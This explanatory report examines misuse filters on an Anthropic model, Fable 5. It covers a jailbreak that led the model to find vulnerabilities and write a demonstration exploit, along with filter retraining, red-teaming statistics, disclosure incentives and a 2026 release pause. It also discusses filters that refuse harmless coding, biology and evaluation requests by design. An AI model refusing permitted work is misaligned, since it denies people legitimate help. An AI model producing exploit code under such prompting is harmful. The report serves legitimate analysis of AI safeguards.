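Researchers at Amazon found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government applied export controls to the model, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it couldn't check their nationality quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a retrained filter on June 30. The filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. There is again no published test against an attacker who adapted to the patch, and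 Anthropic didn't publish a success rate for variants of the technique, so there is no way to tell whether the patch blocks related attacks or only the reported one.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still can't reach anything dangerous. This explanation is plausible, and it shows why counting jailbreaks can exaggerate the danger. But a wide margin also means that the filters refuse harmless requests by design. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the filters refused some test prompts or sent them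 to a weaker model.

Developers also loosen filters after release. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained that filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no attack success rates for either version. Attackers face a new filter after each retraining, whether it was tightened or relaxed, so earlier red-teaming is only partial evidence of its robustness.

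### Attacks that leave no record

A company can count the requests its filters block, but a successful jailbreak may not trigger them. The 0.05% in Anthropic's production figures is the share of traffic the system flagged, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed. Paid red-teaming fills part of this gap because participants, unlike malicious users, have a reason to report their successes. Red-teaming also differs from real use in scale. If the final system's one flaw in 198,000 attempts reflects its true rate, a million attempts by equally skilled people would find about five flaws, any one of which could be enough for a malicious group.

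The public also sees only a selection of the tests. AISI had evaluated more than 30 models before its first trends report in December 2025, but *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that until then AISI had shared results mainly with government and AI companies. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the published cases are typical. There are good reasons to withhold details, since a full account of a working jailbreak would help attackers, and Sharma and colleagues likewise left out some details of their system for security. In June, Anthropic wrote that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Anthropic's old and new filters and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but this is a government's judgment as reported by the company under review.

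The June suspension may have changed what companies want to disclose. A bypass that Anthropic considers minor kept its newest model away from customers for more than two weeks. Other developers now have more reason to find and fix flaws before anyone else does, but also more reason to describe the flaws they report as minor. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use in an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A shared scale would make reports easier to compare if developers aren't the only ones scoring their own flaws.

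### The release pause of November 2026

In an essay on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei also announced a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks.

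The standard a filter must meet rises with the model's abilities, so a defender can improve in every round and still fall behind. A filter that misses a few requests in a thousand may be adequate for a model whose answers add little to what a textbook says, but inadequate for one that can guide a novice through an attack. Amodei's wording doesn't imply that the filters had become worse or that someone had broken them. The quoted passage gives no attack success rate, search time or target, so outsiders can't judge how large the shortfall is or when Anthropic will have closed it.

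An admission of weakness is usually more credible than a claim of strength because it tends to harm the speaker. It is less clear that this admission harmed Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's newly listed shares rose about 7% at the market open after the announcement, and that safety researchers had been criticizing the company for weeks. The essay also argues for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors. None of this shows that the stated reason is false, and one morning's share price is poor evidence of anyone's motives. Anthropic has also backed its statement by reassigning staff. According to Nolan, it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

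In June, Anthropic had called Fable 5's safeguards substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. Both judgments could be correct, because the first compares the filters with earlier ones and the second with what the next models will be able to do.
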